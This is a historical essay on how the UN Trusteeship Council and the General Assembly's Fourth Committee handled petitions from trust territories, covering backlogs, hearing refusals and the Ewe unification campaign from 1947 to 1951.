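The committee had done the detailed work by the time its reports reached the Council, which had a great many to get through. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records*, the committee's 75th report was before the Council at the start of the 1954 summer session, and the 242nd came up at a meeting at the end of the 1959 summer session. At that meeting, the Council considered three reports on petitions from Somaliland together, and the discussion fills about two printed pages. Such a short debate is weak evidence of neglect, because delegates who had already argued a case in committee had little reason to repeat themselves. But it does mean that if a petitioner got a real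 hearing, it was in the six-member committee.

Rule 93 required the Secretary-General to inform the petitioner and the government of the Council's action and to send both the official records of the public meetings at which it had examined the petition. Council and committee meetings were public unless members decided otherwise. The clerk in Tanganyika would therefore have learned the outcome and could also have read what delegates had said about his case.

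In 1956 the Secretary-General told the Council that many of the Secretariat's letters to political organisations in the Cameroons under French administration had come back undelivered because the government had dissolved the organisations. The French delegate suggested writing instead to the individuals who had signed the petitions, and India supported him. The Council took no final decision, but the Secretary-General adopted the suggestion. The Soviet delegate wanted the Secretary-General to report back if too many of those letters were returned too.

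The session that opened in January 1955 ended on 28 March, so the clerk could expect a decision within seven months after the British government received his petition. If it had arrived on 1 December 1954, it would have missed the cut-off by six days. The next session ran from 8 June to 22 July 1955, but the Council did not normally discuss Tanganyika in the summer, and the territory's special representative would probably not have come. Unless Britain agreed to proceed without the representative, the clerk would have had to wait for the session that ended on 6 April 1956, sixteen months after his petition reached London.

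Such waits appear to have been common. According to United Nations tables, the Council disposed of 26 specific petitions from Tanganyika in the winter session of 1955 and only three that summer. For Somaliland, whose annual report the Council discussed in the summer, it disposed of 23 petitions in the winter of 1955, 98 that summer, none the next winter and 141 the next summer. During a two-week session in early 1960, the committee left 295 petitions unexamined because no special representatives had come.

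### The answers

Every petition under the established procedure ended in a resolution, but resolutions differed greatly in what they offered. The United Nations study sorts them into several kinds without counting them. According to the study, in "many" resolutions the Council either decided that the petition called for no action or only drew the petitioner's attention to the government's observations. The study uses a more cautious phrase, "in certain cases", for resolutions that recommended something specific.

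For the clerk, "no action" would have closed the matter. A resolution that drew his attention to the British observations would at least have given him his government's reasons in writing, perhaps for the first time, and he could have shown them to a lawyer or a newspaper. But in such a resolution the Council did not rule on whether those reasons were true. If he wrote again to dispute them without new facts, his letter would normally just be circulated to members.

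Other resolutions told the petitioner that the local courts had jurisdiction, suggested that he appeal to them, or reminded him of his legal or political rights. This was much more useful to someone who did not know that he could sue than to someone who could not afford to. The Council might also reply that it was already looking into the subject. In 1949, for example, it told people who had petitioned about forced marriage and child marriage that its questionnaire to governments covered both, and that it gave the answers due attention. Several resolutions asked the government to deal with the subject of the petition in its next annual report.

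In two kinds of resolution, the Council asked the government to do something on the petitioner's behalf. It could request an investigation and a report on the result. The government was then investigating a complaint against its own officials, but it did have to investigate, and the Council would see what it found. The strongest answer was a recommendation that the government take a particular step or reconsider its decision. The clerk might then have got his post back, but only if Britain agreed, because the Council's recommendations were not binding.

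One resolution could combine several of these. According to the United Nations, the Standing Committee's usual draft began by drawing the petitioner's attention to the observations of the government and its special representative, and added recommendations "wherever necessary". An ordinary reply therefore started from the government's account, and somebody on the committee had to argue for anything more and win a majority. In 1961 the Soviet delegate complained that the committee often did nothing but refer petitioners to the observations. He was an unfriendly witness, but the UN's own description of the committee's drafting gives his complaint considerable support. It is harder to say how often the committee went further, since neither account includes numbers.

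The Council also came to fall short of its promise of an individual resolution for each petition. At its summer session of 1960 it answered 448 specific petitions with 80 resolutions, or between five and six petitions to each. A year later it adopted 28 resolutions for 45 petitions, or fewer than two petitions to each. Grouping made sense when many people complained about the same incident, but it was less satisfactory when their circumstances differed, because one text had to serve for all of them.

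### What the government did afterwards

The Council at first had no special procedure for checking what became of its recommendations. In 1951 it invited governments to report what they had done, but only where it thought this necessary. The Assembly wanted governments to report every year on every recommendation unless excused. The Council put a version of this into paragraph 6 of rule 90. The Standing Committee would name the petitions on which it needed no special information, and the Council expected governments to report on the others.

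In effect, governments now had to report unless the committee excused them, whereas before they had to report only if the Council asked. Governments sent information, sometimes in their annual reports and more often in separate letters to the Secretary-General. But three of the six members who decided which cases to excuse were themselves Administering Authorities, and many resolutions made no request of the government, so it had nothing to report.

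Rule 93 required the Secretary-General to tell the petitioner what the Council had done, but not what the government did next. If Britain had reviewed the clerk's dismissal and reported to the Council that it stood by its decision, no rule would have obliged anyone at the UN to write to the clerk again.

### How many petitions, and how many waiting

The UN's two most-quoted petition totals cover different periods. The United Nations study gives 1,668 petitions for the Council's first fourteen sessions, up to July 1954. Its supplement gives 2,624 by the end of the eighteenth session, in August 1956.

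The supplement's total of 2,624 petitions under the established procedure wrongly includes 261 general-question petitions. The original study counted 1,668 petitions of every kind in the first fourteen sessions, and its session-by-session table adds up to 261 general petitions and 1,407 others. The supplement put all 1,668 in the column for the established procedure, listed the 261 again in the next column, and added 956 specific petitions from the next four sessions to the first column. Without the 261, the total is 2,363. The United Nations supplement for the following years built on the same column, so its total of 3,956 by August 1959 is also too high by 261.

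With that correction, the published tables give these figures for the petitions the Council dealt with:

| Sessions | Established procedure | General questions and anonymous papers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 (1947–54) | 1,407 | 261 | 1,668 |
| 15–18 (1955–56) | 956 | 155 | 1,111 |
| 19–24 (1957–59) | 1,332 | 11,860 | 13,192 |
| 25–33 (1960–66) | 536 | 2,292 | 2,828 |
| Total | 4,231 | 14,568 | 18,799 |

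The first row makes the established procedure look slightly better than it was, because the Council did not separate general petitions from the rest until 1952. Even so, the Council treated fewer than one petition in four individually over its working life. The table also omits thousands of papers that never counted as petitions, including those that Visiting Missions kept.

Petitions were spread very unevenly across the territories. Of the first 1,668, 565 concerned one or both of the Togolands, and 442 came from Somaliland, although the Council had dealt with none from there before 1951. Ten came from New Guinea and six from Western Samoa. One of the Samoan petitions asked for self-government for the whole territory, so the low number over seven years need not mean that Samoans were content.

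The Standing Committee worked much faster than the full Council had, but it did not clear its backlog. At the end of 1954, 342 petitions were waiting for individual examination, along with 42 on general questions. At the next session the Council disposed of 215 specific petitions, more than at any earlier session except the one that ended in July 1953, but new ones kept arriving. In 1956 it carried over 219 from a single agenda. The committee had said in 1954 that it could cope if it met more often between sessions, and the Council changed the rules to allow this. The committee seems to have made little use of the change, since the Soviet delegate remarked in 1961 that it was not really a standing committee because it did not meet between sessions.

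The backlog created a new problem as the territories approached independence. When the Council met in January 1960, it had 393 specific petitions on its agenda and adopted resolutions on only three. The Cameroons under French administration had become independent on 1 January, and the Council decided that 95 petitions from there called for no further action. Later that year it did the same with 24 from Togoland under French administration. These decisions were legally reasonable, since the agreements that gave the Council its authority had ended. But independence did not resolve a petitioner's complaint about a prison sentence or a lost field, which the new government had not caused.

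### The committee's last sessions

The Standing Committee also lost its purpose as trust territories became independent. In the summer of 1961 the Council put off a decision on the committee's future. In January 1962 the Council dropped the remaining petitions from Tanganyika and the Cameroons under British administration, which were no longer trust territories, and sent those from Ruanda-Urundi to the Fourth Committee, the Assembly's committee on trusteeship. It also suspended rule 90 and appointed nobody to the Standing Committee.

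By that summer only Nauru, New Guinea and the Pacific Islands were still trust territories, and they had sent ten petitions. The United Kingdom proposed deleting rule 90, and the Council agreed without objection. It went back to examining petitions itself, as it had in 1947. It adopted a resolution on one of the ten, took other decisions on six and took no action on three. From 1963 to 1966 it examined another twenty petitions and adopted no resolution on any of them.

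## Who was allowed to speak in person?

A small number of petitioners travelled to New York to speak to the delegates, which nobody had been able to do under the League. They addressed either the Trusteeship Council or the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, in which every UN member had a vote. The Council granted hearings selectively, but the Fourth Committee heard almost anyone with a political case.

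### Rule 80

The Council unanimously adopted rule 80, its rule on hearings, in 1947. A petitioner could ask to make an oral statement in support of a written petition he had already sent, and he had to keep to the subject of that petition. In exceptional cases the Council could also hear an oral petition without a written one, provided the Council and the Administering Authority knew its subject beforehand. The Council voted on each request, so nobody had a right to a hearing.

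Because the Council met only twice a year, it soon added a second paragraph to the rule that let its President grant a hearing between sessions. He first had to ask the Administering Authority whether it saw substantial reasons for the Council to discuss the request. If it did, he had to leave the decision to the Council, even if he found the reasons unconvincing. The Authority could delay a hearing in this way but could not forbid one. A petitioner who learned only during a session that he could come might reach New York after the Council had finished with his territory.

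A hearing consisted of a statement followed by questions from the members. The Council followed this pattern with the first petitioner it heard, Sylvanus Olympio, who spoke for the Ewe in 1947. Afterwards the petitioner could only watch the Council's discussion. In 1953, according to the United Nations study of Article 87, one petitioner asked to take part, without a vote, in the rest of the discussion of his territory, and the Council refused. The government's special representative stayed at the table for that discussion, so he could dispute what a petitioner had said, and the petitioner could not reply.

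The Council could reduce this disadvantage by choosing when to hear someone. In June 1954 two vice-presidents of Somaliland's Territorial Council asked to speak. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Trusteeship Council, Fourteenth Session, Official Records* show that the President suggested hearing them after the special representative had answered members' questions, so that members would already understand the problems. The Council agreed without a vote. The two men could therefore respond to the government's account, and they used their hearing to request international financial aid.

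From 1952 most speakers talked about the general situation in their territory. The Council rarely adopted a separate resolution on what they said, but considered it when discussing the territory's annual report or another item. If they had made the same statements in writing, these would have been treated as petitions on general questions, which nobody examined individually. A party leader who wanted independence could therefore speak to the Council without getting an individual answer. Someone with a personal complaint, such as a dismissed clerk, could get an answer but was seldom heard in person. The Meru of Tanganyika, who came in 1952 about their land, were unusual in speaking to both the Council and its Standing Committee on Petitions.

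### Whom the Council refused

In its first fourteen sessions, up to July 1954, the Council received 26 requests for hearings, granted 18 and refused eight. In the next four sessions, in 1955 and 1956, it received 14, granted six and refused eight, according to the United Nations supplement. All six requests granted in this later period came from residents of the territories and concerned general questions already before the Council.

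The 16 refusals were as follows.

| Year | Who asked | Circumstances or reason | Vote, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948, 1949, 1952 | Three individuals | They lived outside the territories concerned | |
| 1953 | Four petitioners from Ruanda-Urundi | The Council thought a hearing would not serve their interests | |
| 1954 | An organisation from the French Cameroons | Its spokesman had just addressed the Fourth Committee | 6 to 5 against, 1 abstention |
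| 1955 | Three petitioners from the French Cameroons | The Council suggested that they see the next Visiting Mission | |
| 1955 | An organisation from British Togoland | It wanted a lawyer from outside the territory to speak for it | 7 against, 1 abstention |
| 1955 | A petitioner from the French Cameroons | He asked the Council to reconsider an earlier refusal | 6 to 6 |
| 1956 | Three dissolved parties from the French Cameroons | France had declared them illegal | 7 to 5 against, 2 abstentions |

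Half of the refusals went to people from the French Cameroons. The Council's reason for refusing the four petitioners from Ruanda-Urundi was the oddest, since they had presumably considered their own interests before asking to speak. In early 1955 the Council referred three petitioners to a Visiting Mission, which did not arrive until the last three months of that year.

The two closest votes fit the Council's even split between administering states and others, although the UN's accounts do not list the votes by country. The request failed because the vote was tied 6 to 6.

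The members who voted against hearing the lawyer argued that it would set a precedent the Council would find hard to control. They also pointed out that the Fourth Committee had turned down a similar request. This is hard to reconcile with the UN's statement that the Committee had granted every request up to then, unless the Committee had agreed to hear an organisation but not the outsider chosen to speak for it.

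### Albert Togney's request

In 1950 J. E. Albert Togney, who was living in Paris, asked the UN to invite him to New York to explain the wrongs that Africans were suffering. *Trusteeship Council Official Records, Seventh Session, Annex, Volume II* (1950) summarizes his petition. Togney, who had volunteered for the Free French Forces, wrote that General de Gaulle had promised the African peoples independence within the French Union after the liberation, but that France still treated the Cameroons as it had under the Third Republic. He had taken the matter to the private offices of two successive ministers for Overseas France without result. He claimed to write on the instructions of the Cameroons' representative assembly and of an association of people from Equatorial Africa.

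The Council passed the request to a preliminary committee of six governments, which met on 14 June. Henri Laurentie, the French special representative, opposed it. He argued that Togney was not qualified to speak for the assembly, that he could add nothing of value from Paris because a Visiting Mission had recently reported on the territory, and that his petition was too general to justify the extraordinary step of an oral hearing. The committee decided the same day to recommend refusing the request.

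Laurentie produced his evidence a week later, when the committee took up the rest of the petition. He had a statement in which the assembly denied that Togney could act for it, and a letter from a chief named Amougou. The chief said he had refused Togney's request for support because the people of the Cameroons did not need Togney's intervention.

The first objection was serious, because Togney claimed a mandate from an elected assembly and the assembly said he had none. But the French comments did not address the association he also claimed to represent. The committee could have asked him for more information, but its report mentions no such inquiry. The other two objections were weaker. Distance from the territory did matter, but Togney wanted to talk about broken promises made by French leaders, and he had been dealing with their ministers in Paris. The Council also went on to hear mostly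 general statements, which weakens the objection about generality.

The Council adopted the committee's draft resolution on Togney without change on 29 June, along with others such as the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Mr. Njaillou Ousmanon concerning the Cameroons under French administration* (1950), which dealt with a postal clerk's conviction. The United Nations study lists the Togney resolution among the 51 that referred petitioners' general points to the discussion of the annual reports. The study's count of refused hearings accounts for all eight without Togney, so the true number of refusals is probably higher than 16.

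### The Fourth Committee

The General Assembly could accept petitions itself but left nearly all of them to the Council. According to the United Nations supplement for the late 1950s, the Assembly used its Article 87 powers directly only through hearings before the Fourth Committee. The Administering Authorities were a small minority in the Committee.

On 22 October 1952 the UN General Assembly's Fourth Committee considered requests from the Meru, the All-Ewe Conference, and the Union des populations du Cameroun (UPC), a nationalist party in the French Cameroons. The debate, recorded in *Fourth Committee, 252nd Meeting* (1952), was mostly about whether petitioners had to go to the Trusteeship Council first.

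The governing states said they accepted the right of petition and disagreed only about procedure. Hopkinson of the United Kingdom worried that the Committee would spend its time on individual complaints rather than broad principles. Pignon of France described the Committee as an organ of appeal, which should hear petitioners only after the Council had dealt with them. Forsyth of Australia predicted an avalanche of requests and thought the Committee might later have to become stricter. Belgium's delegate did not want to hear anyone until the Assembly had decided in principle whether its committees could hear people who did not represent member states.

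Shiva Rao of India replied that the Charter made the Assembly competent to examine petitions and did not require anybody to go to the Council first. He also thought it psychologically important for the inhabitants to be able to appear before the Assembly. Calero Rodrigues of Brazil granted that a large number of requests might force the Committee to reconsider, but noted that it had received only three. He added that petitioners were entitled to be present when the Assembly decided their fate.

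India and Brazil had the stronger legal argument, because Article 87 names the Assembly before the Council. The case for going to the Council first was stronger on practical grounds, since members who had already read a file and the government's reply could ask better questions. But it assumed that the Council would hear petitioners. Governing states had told petitioners in 1952 to try the Council first, yet in early 1954 the Council refused to hear the Cameroonian organisation on the ground that the Assembly's Fourth Committee had just heard its spokesman.

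The Committee agreed to hear the Meru by 39 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the UPC by 37 votes to 10, with five abstentions. It also agreed to hear the All-Ewe Conference. The American delegate, who had voted against the UPC because it had not been to the Council, supported the Ewe request because the Council would probably reach the Ewe question first anyway.

France's case against the UPC resembled its case against Togney. Pignon called the party's points vague, noted that a Visiting Mission would soon be in the territory, and argued that the UPC spoke for very few people, having won 1.5 per cent of the vote in the latest elections. He also said it was really the Communist Party of the Cameroons. These arguments had been enough in 1950 for a committee of six, half of them administering powers, but they persuaded only ten delegations in a committee of the whole Assembly.

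In September 1953 the United Kingdom proposed a sub-committee, half of it drawn from members of the Trusteeship Council, to recommend a procedure for requests and criteria for deciding them. The UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 320th Meeting* records the debate. Pignon pointed out that the Charter says the Assembly "may" accept petitions, not that it must, and accused the Committee of granting requests automatically to avoid responsibility. Sweden and Israel supported the proposal as a practical step. Mexico's delegate said the Committee had already spent far more time discussing the sub-committee than on the seven requests before it, and Indonesia's delegate said petitioners came to the Committee because the Council had not done its job. At least ten delegations declined to support the plan.

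The critics had a point that the majority did not answer well. In 1955 the American delegate told the UN General Assembly that the Committee often did not know what a petitioner wanted to discuss when it considered his request. The Council's rules at least required a petitioner to state his subject. The Committee did agree, unanimously according to the Mexican delegate, not to hear purely personal petitions, so a clerk with a grievance about his dismissal had no better chance of a hearing there than in the Council.

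### What a hearing in the Assembly led to

Hearings in the Fourth Committee often led to further study by the Council. After hearing organisations from Somaliland and the French Cameroons at its 1952 session, the Assembly adopted two resolutions that sent their statements, and the delegates' comments, to the Council for further study. The Council took the Somali statements into account in mid-1953, when it examined that territory's annual report. It postponed the Cameroonian ones until early 1954, when it would have the next annual report and a Visiting Mission's report. Meanwhile, more Cameroonian petitioners had spoken to the Fourth Committee, and the Assembly had adopted another resolution, *Hearing of petitioners from the Trust Territory of the Cameroons* (1953).

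The Assembly could also act on a case after a hearing. In 1953, after hearing representatives of the Ngoa-Ekélé community in the French Cameroons, it made recommendations to France and asked the Council to look into the matter again. But such a resolution needed a two-thirds majority, and the Meru did not get one for their case, even though no delegation had voted against hearing them.

A hearing was still useful to a political party because it put the party's demands before the whole UN membership. On 17 December 1952 Ruben Um Nyobe spoke to the Fourth Committee for the UPC. According to the UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 309th Meeting* (1952), Ryckmans of Belgium began by asking which written petition he had come to support. Um Nyobe answered that the Council's rules allowed hearings without one, and that his party had raised the same questions with the Visiting Mission in 1949.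 Ryckmans replied that the Council's rules did not apply in the Fourth Committee.

Um Nyobe then asked for the unification of the two Cameroons, a legislative assembly and a government council, a date for independence, and the removal of a phrase in the trusteeship agreement that let France administer the territory as an integral part of its own. A rival, Okala of the Parti socialiste camerounais, also spoke. He accused Um Nyobe of following a communist philosophy and defended the existing arrangements as a basis for reform, but he also reported that only 143,934 of the territory's 450,000 school-age children were getting an education. The Committee's willingness to hear nearly everyone also helped France, because France's supporters could come too.

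### Getting to New York

Rule 80, which governed hearings, did not cover petitioners' travel costs. Um Nyobe said that a public subscription had paid for his journey and referred delegates to an article about it in *Paris-Match*. Three organisations that the Council had agreed to hear by 1954 sent nobody. The UN study does not explain why, but the cost of the journey is a likely reason. This cost favoured parties with many members and people who already lived in Europe or America, although the Council tended to turn down applicants who lived outside their territory.

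Petitioners could also face pressure at home. On 24 October 1952, two days after the Fourth Committee agreed to hear the UPC, the Territorial Assembly in the French Cameroons passed a motion against the hearing. By Um Nyobe's account, its members objected that his party had won no seats, that a hearing would raise its prestige, and that it had bypassed the French government and the Visiting Mission. He answered that the assembly itself represented the territory badly, with 18 councillors for 12,000 French inhabitants (fewer than 700 people each) and 32 for three million Cameroonians (more than 90,000 each). His figures weaken the assembly's motion as evidence against a petitioner, though they do not make the UPC more representative.

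The UPC called a public meeting in Douala on 1 November to demonstrate its support. According to Um Nyobe, the French authorities banned it and police occupied the hall. He also feared prosecution under Article 80 of the French Criminal Code, which punished attempts to detach territory from the Republic. He thought France might one day use the article against people who campaigned for independence, because the trusteeship agreement treated the Cameroons as an integral part of French territory. The Charter listed independence among the aims of trusteeship, but a petitioner who asked for it took this risk in public and under his own name. Um Nyobe did not report any charge against himself.

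### Hearings after trusteeship

The Assembly later extended hearings to people whom Article 87 did not cover. The 1956 opinion of the International Court of Justice allowed them for South West Africa. In later decades the Fourth Committee heard petitioners on Western Sahara, the Falkland Islands and Guam. The UN treated these as non-self-governing territories, its term for colonies and similar dependencies outside the trusteeship system. The Committee was still hearing petitioners in 2016, long after the last trust territory ceased to exist.

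Governing states continued to dispute the Committee's competence, sometimes on narrower grounds. The Committee heard petitioners on the Pacific Islands, the strategic area under the Security Council, although Australia, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Nordic countries maintained that it had no power to do so. The Pacific Islands were by then the last trust territory, and the only place on the Committee's list whose inhabitants had a right of petition under the Charter's trusteeship chapters.

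## What did the Ewe petitioners ask for, and what did they get?

The Ewe asked the United Nations to put their whole country under one administration. They live on the Gulf of Guinea in West Africa, and by their leaders' count there were about a million of them in 1947, divided among the British colony of the Gold Coast and the trust territories of British Togoland and French Togoland. Over the next thirteen years the UN heard their spokesmen, sent missions and adopted a series of resolutions on their case. By 1960 the Ewe were still divided, between the independent states of Ghana and Togo.

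### A country in three parts

Sylvanus Olympio, a political leader from French Togoland, put the Ewe case to the Trusteeship Council on 8 December 1947. He devoted much of his statement to history (UN Trusteeship Council, *Eleventh Meeting*, 1947).

Germany and Britain had divided the Ewe in 1884. Germany took about three-quarters of their land, and Britain added the rest, a wedge east of the lower Volta river, to the Gold Coast. A customs union made the border easier to live with from 1894, but Germany ended it in 1904 to shift trade from the British port of Keta to its own port, Lomé. British and French troops occupied German Togoland in 1914. After the war Britain handed about two-thirds of the colony, including Lomé, to France and kept a strip next to the Gold Coast, so two colonial borders now ran through Ewe country.

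Olympio showed that officials had known that dividing the Ewe would cause resentment. In September 1914 Sir Hugh Clifford, the governor of the Gold Coast, warned London that any new division of the Dagomba, a northern people whom the old border had split, would cause keen resentment, and that the same applied to the Ewe districts. The two governments drew a new border that satisfied the Dagomba but left the Ewe divided. Ewe chiefs protested to the British colonial secretary in 1919, asking for British rule and comparing themselves to the people of Alsace and Lorraine after Germany annexed those provinces in 1871.

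The League of Nations gave the Ewe petitioners little. In 1928 villagers from Womé, in French Togoland, petitioned it because the border ran between their homes and their farms. The governments assured them that they would keep their rights to land on the other side. That year a member of the League's Permanent Mandates Commission raised the criticism that the border ignored language and tribe. The governor of the Gold Coast, Sir Ransford Slater, admitted that some southern tribes were dissatisfied, but said it was British policy to keep the tribes from reopening questions settled in 1919 and 1922.

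The Second World War turned the border from an inconvenience into a grievance that politicians could organise around. French Togoland came under the Vichy regime in 1940, and contact across the border became difficult and at times impossible. In 1946 chiefs and elders signed a convention calling for unification, and a new organisation, the All-Ewe Conference, began to coordinate the demand in all three territories.

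### The petitions of April and August 1947

The All Ewe Conference (1947) wrote its first two-page petition on behalf of members from both Togolands, and the UN issued it on 10 April. Its second petition, dated 9 August, took 24 pages to describe the country and its history and ask to add an oral statement. By December the Council had nine petitions from the Togolands on its agenda, including the 1946 convention.

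Olympio later recalled that the Ewe sent their first petitions through the two Administering Authorities, France and Britain. The two governments answered with a joint memorandum, which they distributed in their zones of Ewe country as well as in New York.

Olympio told the Council that the Ewe were asking only for a single Administering Power and had not yet considered what political organisation they would want under self-government. Even this would have required France to give up its part of Ewe country to Britain, or Britain its part to France, unless both withdrew in favour of someone else. Olympio did not say in his statement which government he preferred. The Council could not have moved the border by itself, because Article 79 of the Charter required the states directly concerned to agree to any change in a trusteeship agreement. The Council also had no powers over the Gold Coast.

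Olympio knew about this last difficulty, since the two governments had relied on it. He asked whether his people should go on suffering merely because some of them lived in a colony, and argued that the Charter's chapter on dependent territories declared the interests of all their inhabitants paramount. His argument is hard to answer on grounds of justice, but it was weaker in law because that chapter gave people in colonies no right to petition.

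### Olympio at the Council table

The Council telegraphed its invitation on 20 November, eighteen days before the hearing, and Olympio passed on the chiefs' regret that none of them could make the journey in time. He began in French, telling the French delegation that he would continue in English because he also spoke for Ewe under British administration. A UN crew filmed the hearing. The shot list, the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council 2nd Session* (1947), describes him as advocating the unification of "two parts of Eweland into one part", but omits the Gold Coast, the third part he had described.

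Much of his statement dealt with the joint memorandum. The table gives the governments' arguments as he described them.

| What France and Britain argued | What Olympio answered |
|---|---|
| Ewe in the French zone wanted the old German Togoland back, while those in the British zone wanted a state of their own | Ewe in all three territories wanted a single administration |
| Relations between the Ewe and the northern peoples were doubtful | His party worked for good relations, and northern peoples whom the border divided would also vote to live together |
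| Smaller tribes lived inside Ewe country | They had intermarried with the Ewe and adopted their language and customs; the four in the British zone numbered about 8,000 |
| Some signatories of the 1946 convention lacked standing | All but one were chiefs or traditional rulers, whatever became of the councils over which they presided |
| A separate Ewe state would be too small | He agreed, and thought this a good reason not to leave the Ewe in three smaller pieces |
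| League bodies had recognised substantial progress in the territories | The same bodies had accepted the partition, and no inhabitant could comment on the reports they approved |

He added that neither zone had a permanent road in Ewe country, a secondary school, or a proper hospital. The one technical school, he said, dated from German times, and missionaries now used it more as a factory than as a school.

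Olympio's answer about the north was his weakest. Official figures put the number of people from other tribes in the two Togolands at about 600,000, and he had no mandate from them. He could say that the Dagomba or the Moba would welcome union, but nobody had asked them. In 1951 northern chiefs left his party to form their own, according to a chronology in the University of Central Arkansas' *French Togoland (1946-1960)*.

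The two governments offered a consultative commission for Togoland instead of unification, with two representatives of the inhabitants and a permanent secretariat. Olympio objected that they had not defined the commission's powers or explained how the two representatives would be chosen, and that they would appoint the whole secretariat themselves. The governments mentioned the customs barrier between the zones but gave no date for removing it. Olympio called the proposals "hopelessly inadequate" and asked the Council to send a mission to investigate on the spot.

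Khalidy of Iraq asked how far a plebiscite would bear out the petition. Olympio replied that the governments' joint memorandum described the Comité de l'unité togolaise, the main unification party in French Togoland, as representing the greatest portion of the Ewe there. The reply was effective in debate because the governments could hardly dispute their own document, but it did not cover the British zone or the Gold Coast, for which Olympio relied on the chiefs' signatures.

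Forsyth of Australia was more sceptical, and his questions proved more useful. He asked what practical harm the border did. Olympio talked first about schools. He said his son had gone to a British school and that a boy from a French one turned out differently, because France wanted its colonial subjects to think like Frenchmen. He conceded that having two governments would be no real disadvantage for health if both ran good services. Forsyth, whose country administered trust territories, kept pressing for concrete examples until Olympio explained that nobody could cross without a passport and that exit regulations stopped people from bringing goods across without paying duty. A man working in Lomé could not change his francs into sterling to send money to his wife in Keta, or even send her local maize. Olympio said this was "a misery" to many people.

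That exchange was the best part of the hearing, and no written procedure would have produced it. But the two governments could reduce the hardship he described without giving up any territory, which made it easy for them to treat the whole problem as one of customs posts and currency. Olympio saw this risk, and when Liu Chieh of China asked whether the governments' measures were acceptable, he called them a makeshift and said that the problem would come up again sooner or later.

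Olympio summarised the outcome five years later, in the UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 300th Meeting* (1952). He said that in resolution 14 (II) the Council concluded that the request represented the wishes of most of the Ewe people, that more definite arrangements should replace the governments' measures, and that a solution should be sought. Olympio had an interest in presenting the resolution at its strongest, but even in his account the Council did not recommend unification.

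### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments went ahead with their proposed commission, which they called the Standing Consultative Commission. The All Ewe Conference (1948) sent another petition, eight pages long, in June 1948. The mission Olympio had asked for came in late 1949, as part of the Council's first regular tour of West Africa, and the Comité held a big rally for it.

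The mission's special report, dated 17 February 1950, was the most favourable official document the movement had yet obtained. According to Olympio, who quoted from it in 1952, the mission treated the demand as a political problem that had taken the form of "a nationalistic movement", and wanted a solution for the sake of peace and stability in the region. This rejected the view that the problem was one of customs posts, since better border crossings would not satisfy nationalists.

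France and Britain responded by enlarging the Commission and asking it to find out the "real wishes and interests" of the peoples concerned. The Council endorsed the plan in 1950 and said it hoped the Commission would represent the different sections and groups equitably. This was reasonable, because nobody had consulted the north and the Ewe were not the only people in Togoland. But on Olympio's reading, the Council had accepted in 1947 that most Ewe wanted unification, and the Council's own mission had since found a nationalist movement. The new inquiry delayed a decision on how to respond to those wishes.

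It also meant that the outcome depended on who sat on the Commission, and so on how its members were chosen. In the autumn of 1950 the president of the Comité de l'unité togolaise petitioned against the election methods that France had set for its territory. He alleged that officials had arrested and imprisoned people for wanting the elections to follow local custom. Other petitioners contradicted him, and the French delegate defended his government in the Assembly's Fourth Committee on 18 and 31 October.

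The Assembly answered on 2 December with resolution 441 (V), *The Ewe problem*. It urged the Council and the two governments to find an adequate solution as soon as possible, and stressed to the governments the need for democratic elections to the Commission. It recommended that France promptly investigate the practices the petitioners had complained about and report to the Council's next session. It also asked the Council to give the Ewe question a chapter or sub-chapter in its next annual report.

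For the petitioners, this was better than a letter drawing their attention to the French observations. The whole UN membership had taken up a complaint about arrests and set a date for a reply. But the Assembly entrusted the inquiry to the government that had run the elections and was accused of making the arrests. In its resolution, the Assembly noted both the complaint and the petitions that contradicted it, without saying which it believed.

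### How rival petitions worked

People who agreed with the government could petition too. If a chief or a party in the same territory wrote to contradict a complaint, the official who faced it no longer had to rely on his own denial. The Council's members, who worked from papers in New York, then had conflicting African petitions and little means of telling which had more support.

The unification parties insisted that France produced this opposition. S. G. Antor, of the Joint Togoland Congress, an alliance of parties in British Togoland, told the Fourth Committee in 1952 that the French government controlled the Parti togolais du progrès, the main party against unification. His colleague Odame said that its members acted under pressure. Some of them may have, but it is less likely that all the opposition was artificial. The northern peoples had no obvious reason to want a state in which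 better-schooled southerners would hold most of the posts, and an Ewe politician in Lomé could reasonably doubt that he would have much influence in a larger Gold Coast.

The unification side organised its petitioners too. Olympio told the Committee that the All-Ewe Conference had asked all its sections to write to the 1952 mission endorsing a joint declaration, so many of the 2,899 communications the mission received on the question came from a campaign. They could still be sincere, since most petitions start with someone circulating a text, but their number reflected organisation at least as much as opinion.

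Antor's figures had a similar weakness. He claimed that the Joint Togoland Congress had 176,593 members in British Togoland, out of a population of 383,563. That is 46 per cent of everyone there, including children, and would leave few adults outside the organisation. Later in the same meeting he spoke of "at least a third" of the population. However, he said that his organisations kept a membership register that any UN visiting mission could inspect.

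### What governments said in private

By the summer of 1951 France and Britain were proposing a new Joint Council for the two Togolands instead of the enlarged Commission. The US State Department's *The Ewe question in the Trusteeship Council* lists fifteen papers from 3 to 21 July 1951 in which American diplomats recorded some of the bargaining. The first is the minutes of a meeting among the Council's administering members, and the others are mostly telegrams and notes of conversations. Administering and non-administering members had formal equality on the Council, but either group could settle its position beforehand, as the administering members did.

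Pignon (1951), in *Memorandum Transmitted by Mr. Leon Pignon*, gave the American delegation the French case in confidence on 13 July. He began by arguing, as France also did in public, that the hardships of the wartime frontier had vanished, so the advocates of unification had only principles left, and these moved few people. He saw support for this in the territory's election of 17 June.

The rest was about strategy. The Gold Coast, he wrote, was determined to annex British Togoland and all or part of French Togoland. Its leaders in Accra had more prestige, power and organising skill than the Ewe politicians, and would never allow a rival Ewe government on their border. Unification would benefit only the Gold Coast, and the Ewe of French Togoland would end up as a district in one of its provinces. These Ewe were beginning to see this, and France thought it right to give them "time for reflection".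 Meanwhile it would extend the vote to more people, strengthen the territorial assembly and bring Togolanders into executive posts, so that they could later decide their future with full knowledge of the facts. Consulting them sooner, without explaining what was at stake, would be "a sort of deceit".

Pignon, a French colonial official, also appealed to American interests. He warned that if the Gold Coast expanded at France's expense, the precedent could damage "the position of the Atlantic powers in Africa", and that hard new frontiers would interfere with those powers' security concerns. He described the ambitions of the Gold Coast, an African colony on its way to self-government, as a classic form of closed imperialism.

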